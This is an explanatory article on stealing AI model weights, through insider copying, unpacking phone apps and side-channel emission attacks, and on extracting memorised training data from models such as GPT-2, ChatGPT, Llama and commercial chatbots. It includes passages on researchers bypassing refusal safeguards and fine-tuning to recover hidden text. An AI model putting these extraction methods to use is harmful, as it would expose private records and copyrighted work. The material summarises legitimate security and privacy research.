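On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect its seriousness. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

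Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The government could do this without proving to a jury that Ding had meant to help Beijing.

The case shows that an employee with legitimate access can copy valuable secrets for nearly a year. A limit on outgoing traffic would have done little to stop him, because 2,000 pages of text, at 3,000 characters a page, take up only about 6 megabytes. A one-gigabit link carries that in a twentieth of a second. Even with diagrams, the total would be far smaller than a large model.

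Someone who copied secret weights could face the same charge, though a conviction would not make leaked weights secret again. A distiller might claim reverse engineering as a defence, but someone who copied the file would find that much harder to argue.

### Models inside phone apps

An app that recognises objects or faces without an internet connection has to include the model, so anyone who downloads the app can unpack it and look for the weight file. Encrypting the file helps only partly, because the app must decrypt the weights to use them. Someone who controls the phone may then be able to copy them from its memory.

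For the 2021 paper *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, and the researchers extracted models from 66% of those that did.

Models that run on phones are much smaller than frontier models, and losing one usually costs the developer less. The theft can still help an attacker fool the app, because it gives them white-box access to the model. A developer can prevent this kind of theft by keeping the model on a server, but the app then needs a connection and has to send the user's data to that server.

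### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

Cameras, cars and drones also contain models, and manufacturers can lock these devices so that their owners cannot copy the weight file. An attacker can still sometimes work out the weights by measuring physical effects such as the chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions while it calculates. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack.

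A chip stores numbers as bits, and switching a bit between 0 and 1 moves a small electric charge. The chip's power use and the electromagnetic field around it therefore depend partly on how many bits change. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight and writes each result into a register (a small store for one number) that held zero. The number of bits that change is the number of 1s in the result. The attacker can calculate that number for every possible weight and compare the predictions with measurements of the chip's power use or electromagnetic field.

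| Input | Result and number of 1s if the weight is 3 | Result and number of 1s if the weight is 5 | Measured emission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11): 2 | 5 (binary 101): 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001): 2 | 15 (binary 1111): 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111): 4 | 25 (binary 11001): 3 | 4.2 |

The correlation between the predictions and the measurements is 0.997 for a weight of 3 and −0.08 for a weight of 5, so 3 is the better guess. A weight of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can tell 3 from 6 if the chip adds the product of weight and input to a running total the attacker knows. With a total of 1 and an input of 1, a weight of 3 gives 4 (binary 100), and a weight of 6 gives 7 (binary 111).

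A real chip performs many other operations at the same time, and their emissions mostly drown out the signal. The attacker has to repeat the measurement with many different inputs until the noise averages out.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used this method on two small Nvidia computers made for devices such as cameras and drones. The researchers removed the heat sinks and placed an electromagnetic probe by the circuits that power the processor. The target was EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier. A layer of this network adds up many products of weights and inputs, which the processor has to do in steps. By predicting the running total after each step, the researchers could find the weights a few at a time. For a 16-bit weight between −5 and 5, they had to test only about 35,000 possible values.

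| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Layers they came from | First two | First |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the measurements | 10 days | 1 day |

Horvath and colleagues counted a weight as recovered when its true value ranked first among all the candidates. They did not extract a whole model. EfficientNet-B0 has millions of parameters, and each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to calculate once the measurements were ready. At that rate, one machine would need more than 11 years for a million weights, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. On the Orin Nano, each step in the deeper layers combines four 8-bit weights, so there are about 4.3 billion combinations to test. The researchers thought full extraction was too expensive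 for them, but not for a well-funded company or state.

Their attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and has an identical device to practise on. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed how to find the architecture of a network running on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip, on a Coral Dev Board. They scanned the chip's surface in a 10-by-10 grid to find the best place for the probe. Then they recovered the network one layer at a time by running possible layers on the same device and choosing the one whose emissions best matched the target's.

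This gave them the type, size and other settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy, on networks including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. It did not give them the weights, so the copied design would have to be trained before it was useful. An attacker could in principle find the architecture this way and then look for the weights as Horvath and colleagues did, but the two teams worked on different chips.

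Neither experiment shows that someone could steal a frontier model from a data centre in this way. The attacker would have to get a probe next to the processors, and one probe would not be enough because a large model runs on many processors at once. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who also attacked the Edge TPU, say that physical access makes small devices vulnerable to attacks that are not feasible in a data centre. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

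Device makers can add shielding or electrical noise, or randomise the order of the multiplications so that the attacker does not know which weight a measurement belongs to. They can also combine the intermediate results with random numbers, a technique called masking, but this slows the device down. Nvidia acknowledged the findings of Horvath and colleagues and recommended that users prevent physical access, which is hard to do when the device's buyer may be the attacker.

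### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attackers it should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security tests |
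| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a single unknown flaw does not expose the weights. A developer with excellent network security can still have its model stolen through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy.

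The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers run and test a model without reading its files would ease this conflict.

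Most of them agreed that confidential computing is valuable. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them then. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware must also prove that it is running approved software before it receives the decryption key. An administrator who copied the computer's memory would get only encrypted data.

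RAND judged in mid-2024 that this would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, but was not yet ready for production use. Even with it in place, a flaw in the approved software could leak the weights, and an attacker could still learn from the model's answers.

RAND also wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies. In a later report on protecting the research insights behind AI models, RAND estimates that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices that match the measures at lower levels. This estimate is not based on an inspection.

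In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. It reported more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing traffic. Anthropic aimed these protections mainly at attackers without a state's resources and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state operations.

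## Why does a model repeat its training data, and how is the data found?

A model's weights can hold pieces of its training data. An attacker doesn't need the weight files to get this data, because the model may output it in response to an ordinary query.

Developers rarely want a model to store text, but doing so lowers the training loss. The loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of 1 to every token that actually came next. With most text, a model lowers its loss by learning grammar, facts and style that also help it predict other text. No such pattern predicts the digits of a phone number. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3 on each one, and it can reduce that only by storing the number.

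Unusual strings also change the weights most during training. The gradient for the correct token's logit is −0.9 for a digit to which the model assigns a probability of 10%, but only −0.05 for a word to which it assigns 95%. Each further copy of the phone number in the training data pushes the weights in the same direction.

### Planted secrets

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested how readily a model repeats its training data by planting made-up secrets in it. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small model of about 600,000 parameters to predict the text one character at a time. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits of the number, the model completed the number.

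The model was too small to contain all the news. Rounding its parameters to 8 bits reduced it to about 0.6 megabytes, while the compressed news took up 1.7 megabytes. A planted number was still the most probable of all possible numbers.

They needed a way to measure memorisation that did not depend on how ordinary a text was. "Thank you for your email" has a high probability in any model of English, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Their measure, exposure, therefore compares a planted secret only with other secrets of the same form that they could have planted but didn't. They rank all of these by the probability the model gives them, and calculate:

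exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

Suppose the planted secret is a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the PIN 5,000th, its exposure is 1, which is what chance would give. If the PIN ranks 40th, its exposure is 8, and an attacker who guesses in the model's order needs 40 guesses. If it ranks first, its exposure is log₂ of 10,000, or 13.3, which is the maximum. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

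In one experiment, researchers planted a nine-digit number in a model's training data and ranked all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. The planted number came first, with an exposure of about 30. It was 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Yet someone who typed the beginning of the sentence and accepted the model's suggestions would not have seen the number, because it began with 2 and the most probable first digit was 0.

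The researchers found it with a search that keeps a list of partly completed numbers and always extends the most probable one. Adding a digit can never raise a number's probability, so the first complete number to reach the top of the list is the most probable. The search took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

In the exposure tests, models memorised while they were still learning, before their predictions on new text started to get worse. Many people had assumed that memorisation happens only after that point, when a developer trains a model for too long. The planted number had an exposure of 3 after a single pass through the data and 8 after three passes. In another test, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the model's predictions on new text were at their best.

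The researchers recovered real secrets as well as planted ones. They trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence a US regulator had published, and their search found three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they looked for. But a secret is much harder to find in a model with far more training data. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the next words of an email, was trained on billions of word sequences. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times in that data reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the search to recover it.

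Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models, because a secret can rise in the ranking even if the model never outputs it.

### Generating text and ranking it

Exposure is a test for developers, who know what they planted, but an attacker usually doesn't know what to look for. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, solved this problem by having a model generate a large amount of text, then ranking the results by signs that they came from the training data. As Wang and Luan put it, this reduces extraction to membership inference.

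The researchers attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens with each of three methods. In the first, the model started without a prompt. In the second, the first 20 tokens were sampled more randomly than usual to make the text more varied. In the third, the model continued a snippet of 5 to 10 tokens from a web page.

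The simplest ranking test is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity suggests memorisation, but GPT-2 also had low perplexity on dull text, such as the same phrase repeated many times.

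The better tests pick out text that is surprisingly easy for GPT-2 in particular to predict. One compares the text's perplexity with its size after compression by zlib, a common program for shrinking files. Suppose two samples have the same low perplexity, but one shrinks to 200 bits and the other only to 1,600. The first is probably a repeated phrase, which any model could predict. The second has no pattern that zlib can use, so it was probably in GPT-2's training data.

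The researchers picked 100 high-ranking samples for each combination of method and test and searched for them online. OpenAI checked the samples against the real training data. The table shows how many they confirmed as memorised.

| Test | From nothing | More random start | Web snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lower perplexity than in the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
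| Lower perplexity than in the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Low perplexity for its compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Low perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Lower perplexity than the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 604 memorised texts from 1,800 candidates. Most were harmless, such as news, software licences and error logs, but 16 contained contact details of private individuals. One gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the material had since disappeared from the web. They also recovered a whole file of 1,450 lines by prompting the model with a fragment of source code and continuing from there.

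Several memorised strings each came from a single document. One was a random sequence of 87 characters that occurred ten times, all on one web page. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages before training, but that does not remove text repeated within a page.

The 604 texts are a poor measure of how much GPT-2 had memorised in total, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of 600,000 samples. The best test depends on the task. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) found that compression helped only marginally in choosing the true continuation of a passage from several candidates. *AttenMIA* (2026) tests GPT-2 again, using a ranking method based on the model's internal attention values, which only a white-box attacker can read.

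### Finding copied images

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step, also memorise training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) adapted the two-step attack to Stable Diffusion, an 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all.

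The researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't see the model's loss, so they ranked the pictures by how similar they were to each other. Different random noise normally leads to different pictures, even with the same caption, so they flagged a probable copy if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. They compared the pictures in 16 separate tiles, because a shared grey background often made whole pictures look similar.

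Researchers recovered more than a hundred near-exact copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of people and company logos. That is a small number for so many pictures, but they counted only images that closely matched a particular training picture. Stable Diffusion could produce an easily recognisable image of Barack Obama, which didn't count because it matched no particular training photograph. The attack differs from model inversion, which produces a likeness of a person rather than a stored picture.

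### Size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how memorisation grows. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset, the Pile. They prompted each model with a passage from the Pile and had it continue by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They counted the passage as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

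Memorisation increased with three things:

- **The size of the model.** A model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the training set, the more likely the model was to complete it, though it also completed some that occurred only a few times.
- **The length of the prompt.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

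The researchers chose many repeated passages, so these percentages are far higher than they would be for typical text. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

GPT-2 had shown the same effects. From one web page full of repeated links, the largest version reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, the medium version reproduced half of those, and the smallest reproduced none. The prompt could matter just as much. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly after "3.14159" and the first 799 after "pi is 3.14159".

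These trends hold less well between families of models, and a model's size alone is a poor guide to how much it has memorised. T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, completed 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Meta's OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, perhaps because Meta trained it on a version with duplicates removed. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, longer prompts again revealed more memorisation, but the largest version of one model, MT5, memorised less than a smaller version.

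### Memory or a good guess?

A model can correctly continue "1, 2, 3, 4" without having seen that exact text. To find out how many of their matches were guesses of this kind, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had a different training set. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of GPT-Neo's matches must therefore have come from memorized training data.

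*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) includes this distinction in its definition of memorisation. It separates unintended memorisation, which is information about a particular data set, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. As a simplified example, suppose a good model that has never seen a passage needs 40 bits to encode it, and the model under test needs only 10. The 30-bit difference is unintended memorisation. Both models could encode the numbers from 1 to 100 in very few bits, so completing that list would show almost no unintended memorisation.

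They then measured how much a model can memorise by training on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so the model can only memorise it. In GPT-type models, the amount memorised rose with the amount of data and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. That is 1.7% of GPT-2's training text, or a few times more if the model compressed the text.

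The figure can vary between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels on a different family of small models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. That is the amount the models stored, which may be less than the most they could have stored.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until they reach their capacity. As the data set grows beyond that point, unintended memorisation falls and the models generalise more. The remaining memorisation is spread very unevenly across the training data. GPT-2 could reproduce a random string of 87 characters, but it could not have been made to reproduce most of its training pages.

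### Why membership inference is weak on language models

This unevenness makes it hard to tell whether a model was trained on one particular page. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, could hold an average of 0.0036 bits per token at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 3.6 bits for a page of 1,000 tokens. The total loss on two pages of that length that the model wasn't trained on can easily differ by much more. If their average losses are 2.9 and 3.1 bits per token, the difference is 200 bits, so a cut-off on the loss would mostly separate easy pages from difficult ones.

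A stronger attack corrects for how hard the page is to predict. As *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) explains, the attacker trains several reference models in the same way as the target, each on a different part of the data, so that only some are trained on the page. Suppose the average loss on the page is about 2.0 for the models trained on it and about 2.6 for the others. If the target's loss is 2.1, the page was probably in its training data, even though 2.1 might be unremarkable for other pages.

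Training even one reference model for a large language model costs so much that many researchers consider this attack impractical. Some have used a single reference model, which makes the results less precise, and others rely on weaker signals such as the model's loss on the text. An author therefore often can't reliably find out this way whether a company trained on their essay.

The attacks on GPT-2 succeeded with equally simple signals because the task was easier. The researchers could pick the most suspicious samples out of hundreds of thousands and ignore the rest, whereas the author has to test one particular essay, which the model may hardly have memorised.

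### Ten thousand examples from ChatGPT

The 2022 experiment prompted models with their own training text, which a real attacker seldom has. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call data found this way "discoverable memorisation", and data an attacker can get without access to the training set "extractable memorisation". Earlier work had found about 1% of many training sets to be discoverable, but had extracted only some 600 texts from GPT-2.

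Researchers suspected that attackers had been extracting far more training data than they could verify. To test this, they repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine open models with public training data, using five-token prompts from Wikipedia. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched for the output in a sorted index of its training set instead of searching the web by hand. They required a match to be at least 50 tokens long, because news articles too recent to be in the data had no chance overlap with it of more than 25 tokens, apart from quotations.

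Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised. The number of different memorised 50-token sequences ranged from about 365,000 for a GPT-Neo model to 2.9 million for the larger RedPajama model. The old attack had already worked well, and the difficulty had been in checking its results.

The gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant, so it rarely produced the free-running web text in which copied passages appear. This training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. When the researchers found a way of prompting that got past the training, ChatGPT output training data 150 times as often.

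OpenAI's training data is secret, so the researchers checked ChatGPT's output against 9 terabytes of text from public web collections. They confirmed more than 10,000 memorised examples for $200, about 2 cents each, and estimated that more queries could yield ten times as many. Anything ChatGPT had memorised from private sources would not have matched, so the true total may be higher. They reported the flaw to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The prompting method did not work on the other commercial models they tested.

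### Why a single try understates the risk

Most tests of memorisation prompt the model once and use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a user who repeats a prompt can get a different answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates how likely a text is to appear at least once in several tries.

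If one sample produces the text with probability *q*, then *n* independent samples all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.01, that chance is 63% with 100 samples and 90% with 230.

A tester can measure the risk without generating all those samples. Running the real text through the model once gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these probabilities gives *q*. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't write strictly from left to right, using each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

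Greedy decoding can miss a text even when the model is quite likely to produce it. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the model's top-ranked token was correct 36 times in a row. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the original text. Random sampling produced the whole 50-token text with a probability of 16.2%, so six samples would find it about 65% of the time.

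They then measured the effect on 10,000 Enron emails with the Pythia models. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, one try with greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails, while repeated sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. With the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The single-try test can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B on that test, but GPT-Neo leaked more when the researchers allowed repeated tries.

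The greedy test can also overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few queries. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 samples per email before the number of emails with at least a 50% chance of being extracted matched the number found by the greedy test. The higher figures apply to a persistent attacker, who also needs a way to recognise the right answer among many wrong ones. This is often easy for phone numbers and credit card numbers, because the attacker can check them elsewhere.

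With enough tries, a model might also produce a text by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 queries for each email, only 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing in Pythia 2.8B's output, compared with 4.4% of the emails it had trained on.

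## How much training data do commercial models give up, and what reduces it?

A model with a low average rate of memorisation can still have memorised almost all of a particular book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has memorised only about 0.6% of sampled passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

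The researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and the work of authors suing Meta. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, or one try in 1,000. This threshold is demanding because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 85% would fall below it.

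The table shows how much of two books lies within passages that a model would reproduce, on average, at least once in 100 tries or at least once in two tries. The training data for all three models included Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1 try in 100 | At least 1 try in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
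| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The figures were similarly low for most of the 200 books as for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. A longer prompt sometimes revealed much more. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800.

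Models often memorised more of popular books than of others, but the amount memorised from the same book varied widely between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for an Alibaba model. Newer Llama models usually memorised more of a book than older ones of the same size.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on text that the models could not have memorised. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books. When tested on one, it reproduced only famous quotations that the book contained, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama models on novels published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of these novels, no passage had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵ except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

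They then had Llama 3.1 70B write out the first Harry Potter novel, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". It produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers gave it no more of the novel's prose, though they inserted the chapter numbers where it would otherwise have stopped. They ran the model on their own hardware and used a search method that follows several likely continuations at once, which customers of a commercial API usually can't do.

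### Books from commercial models

Commercial providers train their models to refuse some requests and may also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether models would still output long passages from books despite these safeguards. They tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025.

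The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, typically its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any further text. Gemini and Grok complied from the start, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards.

Near-verbatim recall measures the share of a book's words that the output reproduces in order, in long and nearly exact passages. A program finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, joins neighbouring runs if only a few words separate them, and discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Suppose an output contains 60 words of the book, one wrong word, and then the book's next 45 words. The program joins the two runs and counts 105 words. It discards a run of 80 matching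 words that has no neighbouring run to join. If the remaining passages add up to 4,000 words of a 10,000-word book, near-verbatim recall is 40%.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
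| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Experiments on Claude, however, also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are out of copyright in the US.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 matching words, so its low score doesn't show that it had memorised little. The researchers recovered more when they started again from the beginning of each chapter. They warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each and mostly reported the most successful run.

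None of the models could continue a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training data ended. They also could not continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3.

The researchers told the four companies about the method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then the method still worked on some systems, though Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. All four companies have since released new models, which may have memorised different books and may have different safeguards.

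### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that fine-tuning could make a model reproduce text it would otherwise withhold. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into full text.

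The study tested the fine-tuned models on books kept out of the fine-tuning, with 100 attempts at each excerpt. By its measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including single word-for-word passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

The models could not have learned these books from Murakami's, so they must have memorised the long passages before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 405B provided further evidence, because Meta publishes versions from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version reproduced a lot of text and the assistant almost none. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami's books brought most of the text back, which showed that the assistant training had only hidden it, as with ChatGPT.

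The figure of 85–90% is much weaker evidence than the long passages. It counts every word that falls in a matching run of five or more words in any attempt. Cooper, a co-author of both earlier book studies, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that runs this short are often coincidences. Cooper adds that a book of 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. The summaries in the prompts are also half as long as the excerpts and can pass on some of their wording. Liu and colleagues discount any five-word sequence that also occurs in the prompt, but shorter phrases can remain.

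Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the objection. When they tested the models on books by authors left out of the fine-tuning, average coverage was 48.5%, but about three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of 50 or more, or less than 3% of an average book. The share was still high for a few famous titles. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of at least 50 words.

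Cooper also says the paper lacks the control experiments needed to show how many matches are false. Liu and colleagues do report two controls using unrelated books, and say chance matches were well below their results. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored only 7.4% on average, so the summaries alone do not explain the high scores. But fine-tuning may have taught the models to follow a summary's wording more closely, and comparisons with unrelated books would not reveal that. A stronger control would repeat the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were trained.

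### Telling memory from prediction

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of control into a general test, which compares a suspect passage with similar passages the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. If the model gives the suspect passage a higher probability than any of 99 unseen ones, it has probably memorised that passage, because an unseen passage would come first out of 100 only 1% of the time.

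In a test of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the model exactly completed 7.5% of ten-token passages from articles in that data and about 1.8% of those from articles outside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably correct guesses.

A model is much less likely to produce a longer passage by guessing. With 50-token passages from books, the comparison let the researchers identify memorised text in Llama 3.1 70B even when the probability of producing it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. Nobody could obtain such a passage by repeating the prompt, so the researchers reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that the model has demonstrably memorised and that a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce.

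### Recovering the examples used after pre-training

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of general text, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. This second stage is called post-training, and its examples can be expensive to make. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero and Gu, 2025) reports recovering significant amounts of this data from open models.

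They judged matches by meaning instead of exact wording, using a model that converts text into a list of numbers. Two arithmetic problems that use different names but the same method could count as similar, even if they share little exact wording. This test suits the case of a competitor, who needs only a problem that teaches the same skill. It would be a poor test for leaked personal data, because a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else.

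When Barbero and Gu trained a base model on the recovered examples, it gained a meaningful part of the original model's performance. They suggest that distillation may work partly because the student indirectly learns from the teacher's training examples. They did not test closed commercial models.

### Would private records come out as easily?

Famous novels are among the easiest texts to extract because people quote and copy them online, and models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Their results therefore can't be applied to an ordinary book, still less to a private letter.

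Online quotations probably explain only part of this, though. Liu and colleagues searched more than 8 trillion tokens of web text for the passages that their models had produced. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were not there word for word. But 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen, so the models had probably trained on complete copies.

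The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Ahmed and colleagues had the opening of each book and a copy to check the output against. Liu and colleagues needed even more, because they wrote each summary from the excerpt they wanted the model to reproduce. Someone looking for a stranger's medical record rarely has its first lines and may have no way to tell a real record from an invented one.

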